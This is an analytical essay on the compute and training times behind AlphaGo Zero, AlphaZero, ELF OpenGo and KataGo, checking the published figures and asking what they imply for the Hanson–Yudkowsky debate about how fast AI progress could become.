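In a message to a computer-Go mailing list titled *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) compared the supplementary tables of the paper's two versions. The chess and shogi entries are identical. For Go, training time grew from 34 hours to 13 days and self-play games from 21 million to 140 million, but the number of steps stayed at 700,000 and the search at 800 simulations, or 200 milliseconds, a move. Yamashita asked whether this was a typo.

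The difference between the 2017 and 2018 figures probably isn't a misprint, because each set makes sense by itself. In both versions, 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, played the games. The 2017 figures allow 29 seconds of one chip's time per game, enough for 146 moves at 200 milliseconds each. The 2018 figures allow 40 seconds, or 200 moves. Both are ordinary lengths for a game of Go, and a misprint in either the hours or the number of games would have produced an implausible length.

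The more likely explanation is that DeepMind trained the Go program again, playing 200 games for every training step instead of 30. Each step therefore took about nine times as long, but the program needed fewer than half as many steps to pass AlphaGo Lee, presumably because it was learning from more varied games.

AlphaGo Zero turned every position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi boards lack those symmetries. Silver and colleagues (2018) present AlphaZero's 61% score against AlphaGo Zero as proof that a general method can match one that had "eight times as much data". Playing 6.7 times as many games may have been meant to make up for the missing symmetries, which it would roughly do, but this is an inference, and the main text of the paper doesn't explain the change.

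The extra games made little difference to the finished program. AlphaZero scored 60% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero in the preprint and 61% a year later, though under different time controls. The number of second-generation TPUs used to train the network also fell from 64 to 16, but this cannot explain the slowdown, because the training times for chess and shogi did not change.

Tian and colleagues cite the 2018 paper but write that AlphaZero needed eight hours to match the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The eight-hour figure comes from the earlier preprint, where it is the time AlphaZero took to surpass AlphaGo Lee, a much weaker program.

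### The two-hour claim about chess

Somers (2018) wrote in the New Yorker article *How the Artificial-Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games* that AlphaZero began to outplay humans at chess after two hours and the best chess engine after four. The four-hour figure comes from DeepMind. In the 2018 paper and the announcement by Silver and colleagues, the two-hour figure appears only as the time AlphaZero took to pass Elmo at shogi.

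Somers may have mixed up the two games, or someone may have read the chess chart against a human rating. Paul McLellan (2019) did the latter three weeks later on the blog of Cadence, a chip-design software company. He compared the curve with Magnus Carlsen's rating of 2,835 and judged that AlphaZero had passed Carlsen in about half the time it took to pass Stockfish.

The estimate is reasonable, and we can bound it without the chart. If the curve starts near zero and reaches Stockfish at 3,400 after four hours, a straight line between those points would pass 2,840 after 3.3 hours. The real curve rose fastest at the beginning, so it passed that level sooner.

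Changing the anchor makes little difference to this. In December 2017, *Truth From Zero?* noted that the Top Chess Engine Championship rated the latest Stockfish at 3,226, while CCRL rated a version of it above 3,400. With the lower value, the straight line passes Carlsen's 2,840 after 3.5 hours. Converting Carlsen's rating to the engine scale moves his line by even less, to 2,857 under Laskos's rule or about 2,750 under Kaufman's.

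Any self-play inflation would mean that the program passed the human line earlier than the chart suggests, because the ratings are anchored to Stockfish, which is above that line. The claim's larger weakness is that no person played the two-hour checkpoint and the curve measures play at one second a move, whereas Carlsen earned his rating in games lasting hours.

### From hours to chips

Multiplying the hours by the number of chips gives a measure of computation that doesn't depend on how many chips ran at once. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or 2.3 years on a single chip. The table leaves out the few chips that trained the networks, and its last three rows use estimates or sources that the following paragraphs explain.

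| Run | Self-play chips | Time to crossing | Chip-years to crossing | Chip-years for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 4 hours | 2.3 | 5 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,000 TPUs | 2 hours | 1.1 | 7 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 5,000 TPUs | 8 hours | 4.6 | 19 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | 5,000 TPUs | 30 hours | 17 | 178 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 1,000 to 1,500 TPUs (estimate) | 36 hours | 4 to 6 | 8 to 12 |
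| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 9 days | 49 | 88 |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 | 1.4 |

DeepMind did not publish the self-play hardware for AlphaGo Zero, but its games allow an estimate. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is 392 million seconds, or 12.4 years, of play. Finishing in three days would take about 1,500 machines, each playing one game at a time. McAllester (2020) estimates about 8 years and 1,000 machines in the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, which implies games of about 130 moves. Games that short are quite possible, because AlphaGo Zero resigned most lost games. Tian and colleagues' figures for ELF OpenGo imply about 140 moves a game.

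The bigger uncertainty is whether a "machine" means one TPU or the four that AlphaGo Zero used in its matches. One is more likely, because AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, the same speed as AlphaZero's 800 in 0.2 seconds, and the 2018 figures for AlphaZero fit a single TPU playing one game at a time. With four TPUs per machine, AlphaGo Zero would have used 17 to 25 chip-years up to the crossing, and AlphaZero's 17 would no longer look high. The matches between new and old checkpoints add little in either case, since 700 matches of 400 games are less than 6% of the self-play games.

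Leaving out the training chips makes estimates of training time far too short. McLellan calculated that AlphaZero would become world class in under three minutes on a pod of Google's third-generation TPUs, which he put at more than 100 petaflops. He put the first-generation chip at 92 teraflops. By those figures, the 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's training games delivered 460 petaflops, over four times as much as a 100-petaflop pod, so the pod would need about 18 hours. He seems to have based his calculation on the four chips AlphaZero uses to play a match.

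Even careful conversions differ by about a factor of ten. Somers reports that Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who created Leela Zero, would have needed 1,700 years to repeat the Go training on his desktop computer. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues describe a first-generation TPU as similar in speed to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. At that speed, one Titan V would need about 180 years.

### What the re-creations cost

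ELF OpenGo's main run lasted 16 days on 2,000 GPUs, and Tian and colleagues report that the model became superhuman after nine. But it needed about a million of the run's 1.5 million training steps to match the prototype that beat professionals 20–0. At a steady pace, that would be day 11, so the nine-day figure is somewhat low.

Tian and colleagues' 49 GPU-years are equivalent to about 20 to 25 TPU-years, compared with AlphaZero's 17, because each of their GPUs produced about one move a second, against 2.5 for AlphaGo Zero's TPUs. They trained for 500,000 steps at each of three learning rates, the setting that controls the size of each update. They concluded afterwards that 250,000 steps at each might have done nearly as well, which could have halved the length of the run.

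The same paper compares the two DeepMind methods on equal hardware. A small network was trained for 12 hours with each, and the one trained with AlphaZero's method beat the other 100–0. Part of the reason is that AlphaGo Zero's method makes every chip abandon its unfinished games when a better network arrives, and games on the GPUs used in the test took about an hour. So AlphaZero needed more computing power in Go because DeepMind played more games per training step, not because it removed the gate.

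KataGo used far less computing power but took much longer to train. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes a 19-day run on at most 28 GPUs of the same type as ELF OpenGo's. The finished program beat ELF OpenGo's final network in 239 of 400 games at 1,600 playouts a move, after training with about one fiftieth of the GPU time. In shorter experiments, David Wu measured how much each of his improvements reduced the computation needed, and together they account for a factor of about nine. He suggests that differences in infrastructure and implementation explain some of the rest. Game-specific additions, such as telling the network which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder (a forced capturing sequence), account for a factor of only 1.55.

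Wu's paper states that AlphaZero's Go run used 41 TPU-years, compared with 19 in the preprint and 178 in the 2018 paper. Running 5,000 TPUs for three days uses about 41 TPU-years, so Wu may have combined AlphaZero's chip count with the length of AlphaGo Zero's run. Using 178 instead would make KataGo's advantage over AlphaZero larger than Wu's paper implies, although the two programs may not have finished at the same strength.

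A run can take little compute if it stops short of superhuman play. Wu reports that several people had used his code to reach strong or top amateur level in days on a single GPU. Compute alone doesn't guarantee strength. Liu and Wang's QZero used about 2.9 GPU-years, twice KataGo's total, and reached only 5 dan.

### How far a rating error moves the crossing

A self-play curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the effect of a rating error depends on where the crossing falls. After the crossing, a convenient measure is the number of points, g, that the program gains each time its training time doubles. If a rival is really E points stronger than its rating, a crossing at time t moves to about

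t′ = t × 2^(E/g)

The DeepMind papers include few ratings along their curves, but the point where a program overtakes its rival and the finished program's lead over that rival are enough to estimate g roughly. For the two Go curves, the range below comes from the two readings of the three-day AlphaGo Zero's rating mentioned earlier, 4,350 and 4,500.

| Crossing | Points gained by the end of the run | Points per doubling | Crossing if the rival is 100 points stronger | If 300 points stronger |
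|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero past AlphaGo Lee, 36 hours | 610–760 | 610–760 | 39–40 hours | 47–51 hours |
| AlphaZero past AlphaGo Lee, 30 hours | 690–840 | 205–250 | 40–42 hours | 69–83 hours |
| AlphaZero past Elmo, 2 hours | about 400 | about 155 | about 3 hours | about 8 hours |
| AlphaZero past Stockfish, 4 hours | 52–100 | 45–85 | 9 hours or more | not within the run |

The best-known time, AlphaZero's four hours to draw level with Stockfish, is also the most sensitive to the opponent's strength. After five more hours of training, AlphaZero led by only 52 to 100 Elo points in the two published matches. Against a Stockfish 100 points stronger, it would have needed the whole run or longer to catch up. The match leads are an imperfect guide to the height of the training curve, because the matches allowed more time per move and because draws compress chess ratings, but nothing suggests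 that the last part of the curve was steep.

Errors in the other direction matter much less, because they move the crossing back to a steeper part of the curve. GnuGo is rated 431 on DeepMind's Go scale and a random player is far weaker, so AlphaGo Zero must have climbed more than 3,300 points in its first 36 hours, an average of over 90 an hour. The chess curve climbed about 850 points an hour before it passed Stockfish. At that pace, a 300-point error in Carlsen's rating on the chart changes the estimated time of passing him by about 20 minutes, or perhaps an hour or so if the curve had already begun to flatten. The time to pass the best human at chess is therefore better established than the time to pass Stockfish, even though DeepMind published only the Stockfish time.

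In Go, it is uncertain when the programs passed the best human. If AlphaGo Lee's strength was at the bottom of the range consistent with its results in the Seoul match, the best human is about 520 points stronger. AlphaGo Zero would then have become superhuman after about 60 hours instead of 36, and AlphaZero after five to seven days instead of 30 hours.

KataGo's experiments provide a separate check on these slopes. Wu trained versions of the program for about two days with one improvement removed and compared them with the main run. Without global pooling, which lets the network take the whole board into account, the program finished 176 points lower. The main run had reached that level 1.6 times as fast. The six comparisons of this kind imply a gain of 165 to 260 points for each doubling of training, close to AlphaZero's figure in Go. The programs were then about as strong as human professionals,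 so a 100-point error near that level corresponds to 30% to 50% more training time.

An Elo curve can also cross a rival's rating more than once. ELF OpenGo's strength kept swinging during training even after Tian and colleagues lowered the learning rate. When strength swings like this, the first checkpoint to beat a rival may have been at a temporary peak. AlphaGo Zero's developers report smooth progress without such swings, but AlphaZero's published times mark when it "first outperformed" each rival.

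### What the clock leaves out

Reported training times cover only the final run. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. AlphaZero reused AlphaGo Zero's settings and network design for all three games, changing only the learning-rate schedule and the amount of random exploration. Its four hours of chess training therefore benefited from tuning that DeepMind had done on Go.

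The network design added a lot of strength. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one, which is easier to train when it has many layers, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate move and evaluation networks added about 600 more. Subtracting 1,200 points from the three-day AlphaGo Zero's rating gives about 3,150 to 3,300, well below AlphaGo Lee's, so with the older design it might not have overtaken AlphaGo Lee in three days.

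DeepMind's chess training also went beyond the four hours. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues mention trying a different way of representing moves in chess and shogi, which trained slightly more slowly. The 2018 paper adds that several independent runs reached similar strength. That is good evidence that the crossing times were not the luck of one run, but DeepMind has not published the total computing time of these runs.

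The teams that re-created these programs have been more open about their false starts. Tian and colleagues began with AlphaGo Zero's method and switched to AlphaZero's when it proved faster. They changed their prototype's code while it was training, so nobody can reproduce the program that beat the professionals. In one run they accidentally gave the move predictions 1/362 of their intended weight, and the program stalled at about amateur dan level. They also extended their main run to two million steps at a still lower learning rate, with almost no gain in strength. The nine-day figure includes none of this work.

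Wu's paper lists ten experimental runs of about two days each, or 20 days in total, compared with 19 for KataGo's main run. That total covers only the experiments he chose to publish. He also describes earlier informal tests but doesn't give their length.

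## What the hours figures say about the speed of AI progress

News that a program could learn Go in three days, or chess in four hours, soon became part of an older argument about how fast AI as a whole might improve. Since 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, had disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades.

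### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson had expected to prevent sudden gains. A single laboratory built it with a simple design, whereas Hanson expected progress to depend on specialised parts from many companies. And in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them. Yudkowsky had always based his case on AI that improves itself, but he thought AlphaGo Zero suggested that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

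He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but added that people still took centuries to learn it. That comparison makes the program look better than it should, because AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,340 years to play as many. The program learned in so little time because each game took a machine only about a minute.

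Hanson replied that the foom debate was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But software engineers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He therefore thought that one more simple tool was little evidence either way, and that the complexity of broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

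Hanson was right that a Go program can't show how AI will do across the economy. However, his reply would discount almost any single success, so it is hard to say what could count against him. He later partly answered this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, saying that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero's network design arguably qualifies, since two changes to it each added about 600 Elo points.

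### How long the field took

Yudkowsky's article mixes the length of one training run (three days) with the time the whole field took (two years). The second figure includes the work of inventing the method, and it would be much larger if counted from when programs first reached beginner level.

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and likely future of AI, has estimated how long the field took to cross the human performance range in several tasks. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, from a 1957 program at roughly 800 Elo to 2006, when Rybka's rating on the Swedish list passed Garry Kasparov's. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov as the end date, because winning one match doesn't show that a program has the higher rating. The Swedish list is imperfect too, since its makers often had to lower its ratings, but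 chess programs were gaining 50 points a year, so a 100-point error moves the date by only two years.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a figure of more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017. AI Impacts (2020) also gives more than 30 years for English draughts, but only three for image classification, measured from untrained to trained human performance. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 21 years for the video game, from beginner to high professional level.

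Grace's end date for Go relies partly on games between programs. The AlphaGo version that beat Ke Jie in May 2017 lost 89–11 to one that DeepMind revealed in October. Grace reasons that the newer program was better than Ke Jie if the older one could win more than 11% of its games against him. If only a third of the Elo gap between the programs carried over to games against people, the older version would have needed to win more than 33% for the same conclusion to hold. It won all three of its games against Ke Jie and all 60 of its online games, so the date seems reliable.

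The start date is much less certain. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, a program from 1968 could just beat a beginner and one from 1973 played at about 20 to 25 kyu, so the crossing would have taken 44 years or longer. Early programs' ranks also depended on how well the opponent knew them. In computer-go.info's list of human–computer games, the leading program of 1997 beat two of three trainee professionals who gave it an 11-stone handicap, and the next year a strong amateur gave another leading program 29 stones and won.

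The crossing takes about a decade only if the count starts at strong amateur level, which programs reached around 2008:

| Date | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Crazy Stone | won the small-board (9×9) gold medal at the Computer Olympiad with the new tree search |
| August 2008 | MoGo, on a supercomputer | beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone, on an eight-core PC | beat a 4-dan professional with seven stones |
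| 2010 | Zen | reached 3 dan on the KGS server |
| March 2012 | Zen | beat Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan, with five stones and then with four |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | beat Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan, with four stones |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | lost to Cho Chikun, 9 dan, with three stones |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | beat Fan Hui, 2 dan, 5–0 without a handicap |
| November 2015 | DolBaram | lost to a 7-dan professional with four and five stones, won with six |
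| March 2016 | AlphaGo | beat Lee Sedol, 9 dan, 4–1 without a handicap |
| March 2016 | Zen | beat Kobayashi Koichi, 9 dan, with three stones |

Most of these results are single games, and the British Go Association doubts how seriously the professionals took some of them. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. The handicap that programs needed fell from nine stones to four in less than four years, then by only one more stone over the next four years, until AlphaGo needed none.

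Progress in computer Go took as long as it did partly because the field had to wait for new ideas. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that from about 2000 to 2006 Go programs gained little from faster processors because they could not use the extra power. DeepMind's thousands of chips would therefore have been of little use to a Go programmer in 2004. According to Plaat, researchers treated an early attempt to evaluate Go positions with random playouts as a curiosity, and little happened for ten years. Two researchers revived the idea in 2003, and combining it with tree search produced a breakthrough in 2006.

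### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaGo Zero?

In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared DeepMind's progress in Go with the field's earlier pace. He estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, using "stone" for a fixed rating gap of about 200 to 230 Elo points. By his count, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, and one of those stones came from using more computing power, so its gain was roughly in line with the earlier pace.

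The larger departure came afterwards. DeepMind's ratings put its best system about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, or 16 years of progress at 200 points a year. Only five years had passed, so the system was 11 years ahead of that pace. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate Elo gaps. This left seven to nine years, though his final best guess was ten.

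Self-play inflation matters a great deal because Christiano's estimate uses the height of the curve. AlphaGo Zero's published lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,446 points, but its 100–0 win shows only that the lead is at least about 570. Using 570 reduces the 11 years to between six and seven, or between four and five after the allowance for hardware. The rating gap between AlphaGo Lee and the older programs is also disputed by up to 1,000 points, and subtracting all 1,000 would leave AlphaGo Zero roughly on schedule.

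The handicap games provide a check that needs no Elo ratings. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, while Zen, one of the best other programs, needed three stones against Kobayashi. At an improvement rate of one stone a year, AlphaGo was about three years ahead of its rivals, partly because it ran on far larger hardware. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than that version, so a lead of several years is more credible than no lead, but an estimate as precise as ten years is hard to defend.

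Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made the history look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he relied on dated from before AlphaGo. He attributed the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before DeepMind, and argued that jumps become rarer as a technology attracts large investment. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports him insofar as it finds large technological jumps uncommon in general.

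In a separate exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with little new technology. A small technical step can therefore produce a large gain in performance. Christiano can accept this about Go, so they disagree about whether AI research, when it starts to run itself, will resemble Go before 2015 or a crowded industry.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on who is watching. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that AlphaGo improved continuously, but that people outside DeepMind saw an abrupt jump. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui private until January 2016, so the public did not know about it when another Go program, DolBaram, lost even with a five-stone handicap in November 2015.

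### What inflation leaves standing

Yudkowsky's argument depends on later checkpoints being stronger than earlier ones and on the finished program beating the best humans, and hardly at all on the height of the Elo curve. Rating inflation usually preserves the order of checkpoints, though Leela Chess Zero's network 303 was weaker than network 223 despite its higher rating. Moving AlphaGo Zero's crossing time from 36 hours to 60 makes no difference to a comparison with decades. Hanson's reply is also unaffected, because it concerns how many tasks a system can do.

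Claims about the rate of progress are more vulnerable because they depend on the choice of rating scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post for CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten explained that exponentiating Elo ratings turns a steady rise into an exponential one without changing the predictions about who will win. He preferred Elo because chess federations had already chosen it to classify human players, and on that scale computer chess had improved steadily, without an explosion. A reader objected that we have only an ordering of players from worse to better, so any growth rate is arbitrary. The date on which a program first beats the champion does not depend on the scale.

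Felten also expected progress in chess to level off soon, because the best programs were approaching perfect play. If a player errs on 1% of moves and makes 50 moves a game, about half its games contain no error. It should at least draw those games against a perfect opponent. That gives it a score of 25% or more, which puts it within about 200 Elo points of perfect play. Felten cited an estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play. One engine list has since rated Stockfish near 3,800, so the ceiling may be higher, or the list may exaggerate rating differences.

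### What a fast run does support

AlphaZero's chess curve passed Magnus Carlsen's rating and flattened near Stockfish's, several hundred points higher. Nothing in self-play makes progress stop at the human level, because the program's opponent is always about as strong as the program itself. It has as much to learn from games just above the best human's level as from games just below it. A program that only imitates people would have no stronger players to imitate once it reached that level.

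Once researchers have a working method and enough hardware, learning need not slow down as a system passes through the range of human skill. A run can still stop below the top of that range, as QZero's did at 5 dan.

We can't tell from the hours figures how long it will take to find the next method, and we can infer little from them about tasks that lack Go's advantages. Another reader of Felten's post, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, noted that chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, have a fixed set of moves and have an obvious winner. AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million games when it passed AlphaGo Lee. If each attempt at a task took an hour in the physical world, 2.5 million attempts would take 285 years one at a time, or more than three months on a thousand machines.

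AI may still advance quickly on such tasks by other means. General-purpose language models learned first from human text and have taken years to move through the human range. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* places them at the level of average humans on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, and forecasts that they will reach the level of top performers by October 2027. A commenter objected to the labels because average humans and domain experts still have jobs. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* finds almost only linear trends in the abilities of 21 models, though Felten's point about choosing a scale also applies here.

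These results fit neither side of the 2017 exchange well. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long. But the models passed through the human range over several years and many training runs, more gradually than AlphaGo Zero's example suggests.

Recent forecasts of very rapid progress don't rely on game curves either. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts by estimating how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes a smaller AI speedup of research before that point.

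Christiano agreed that if AI systems improved other AI systems the way AlphaZero improved at chess, progress would be "extremely fast". The comparison fails if AI research can't get its results as quickly as a game program does. David Wu's published experiments on KataGo took about two days each, while AlphaGo Zero finished more than three million games in two days of training.
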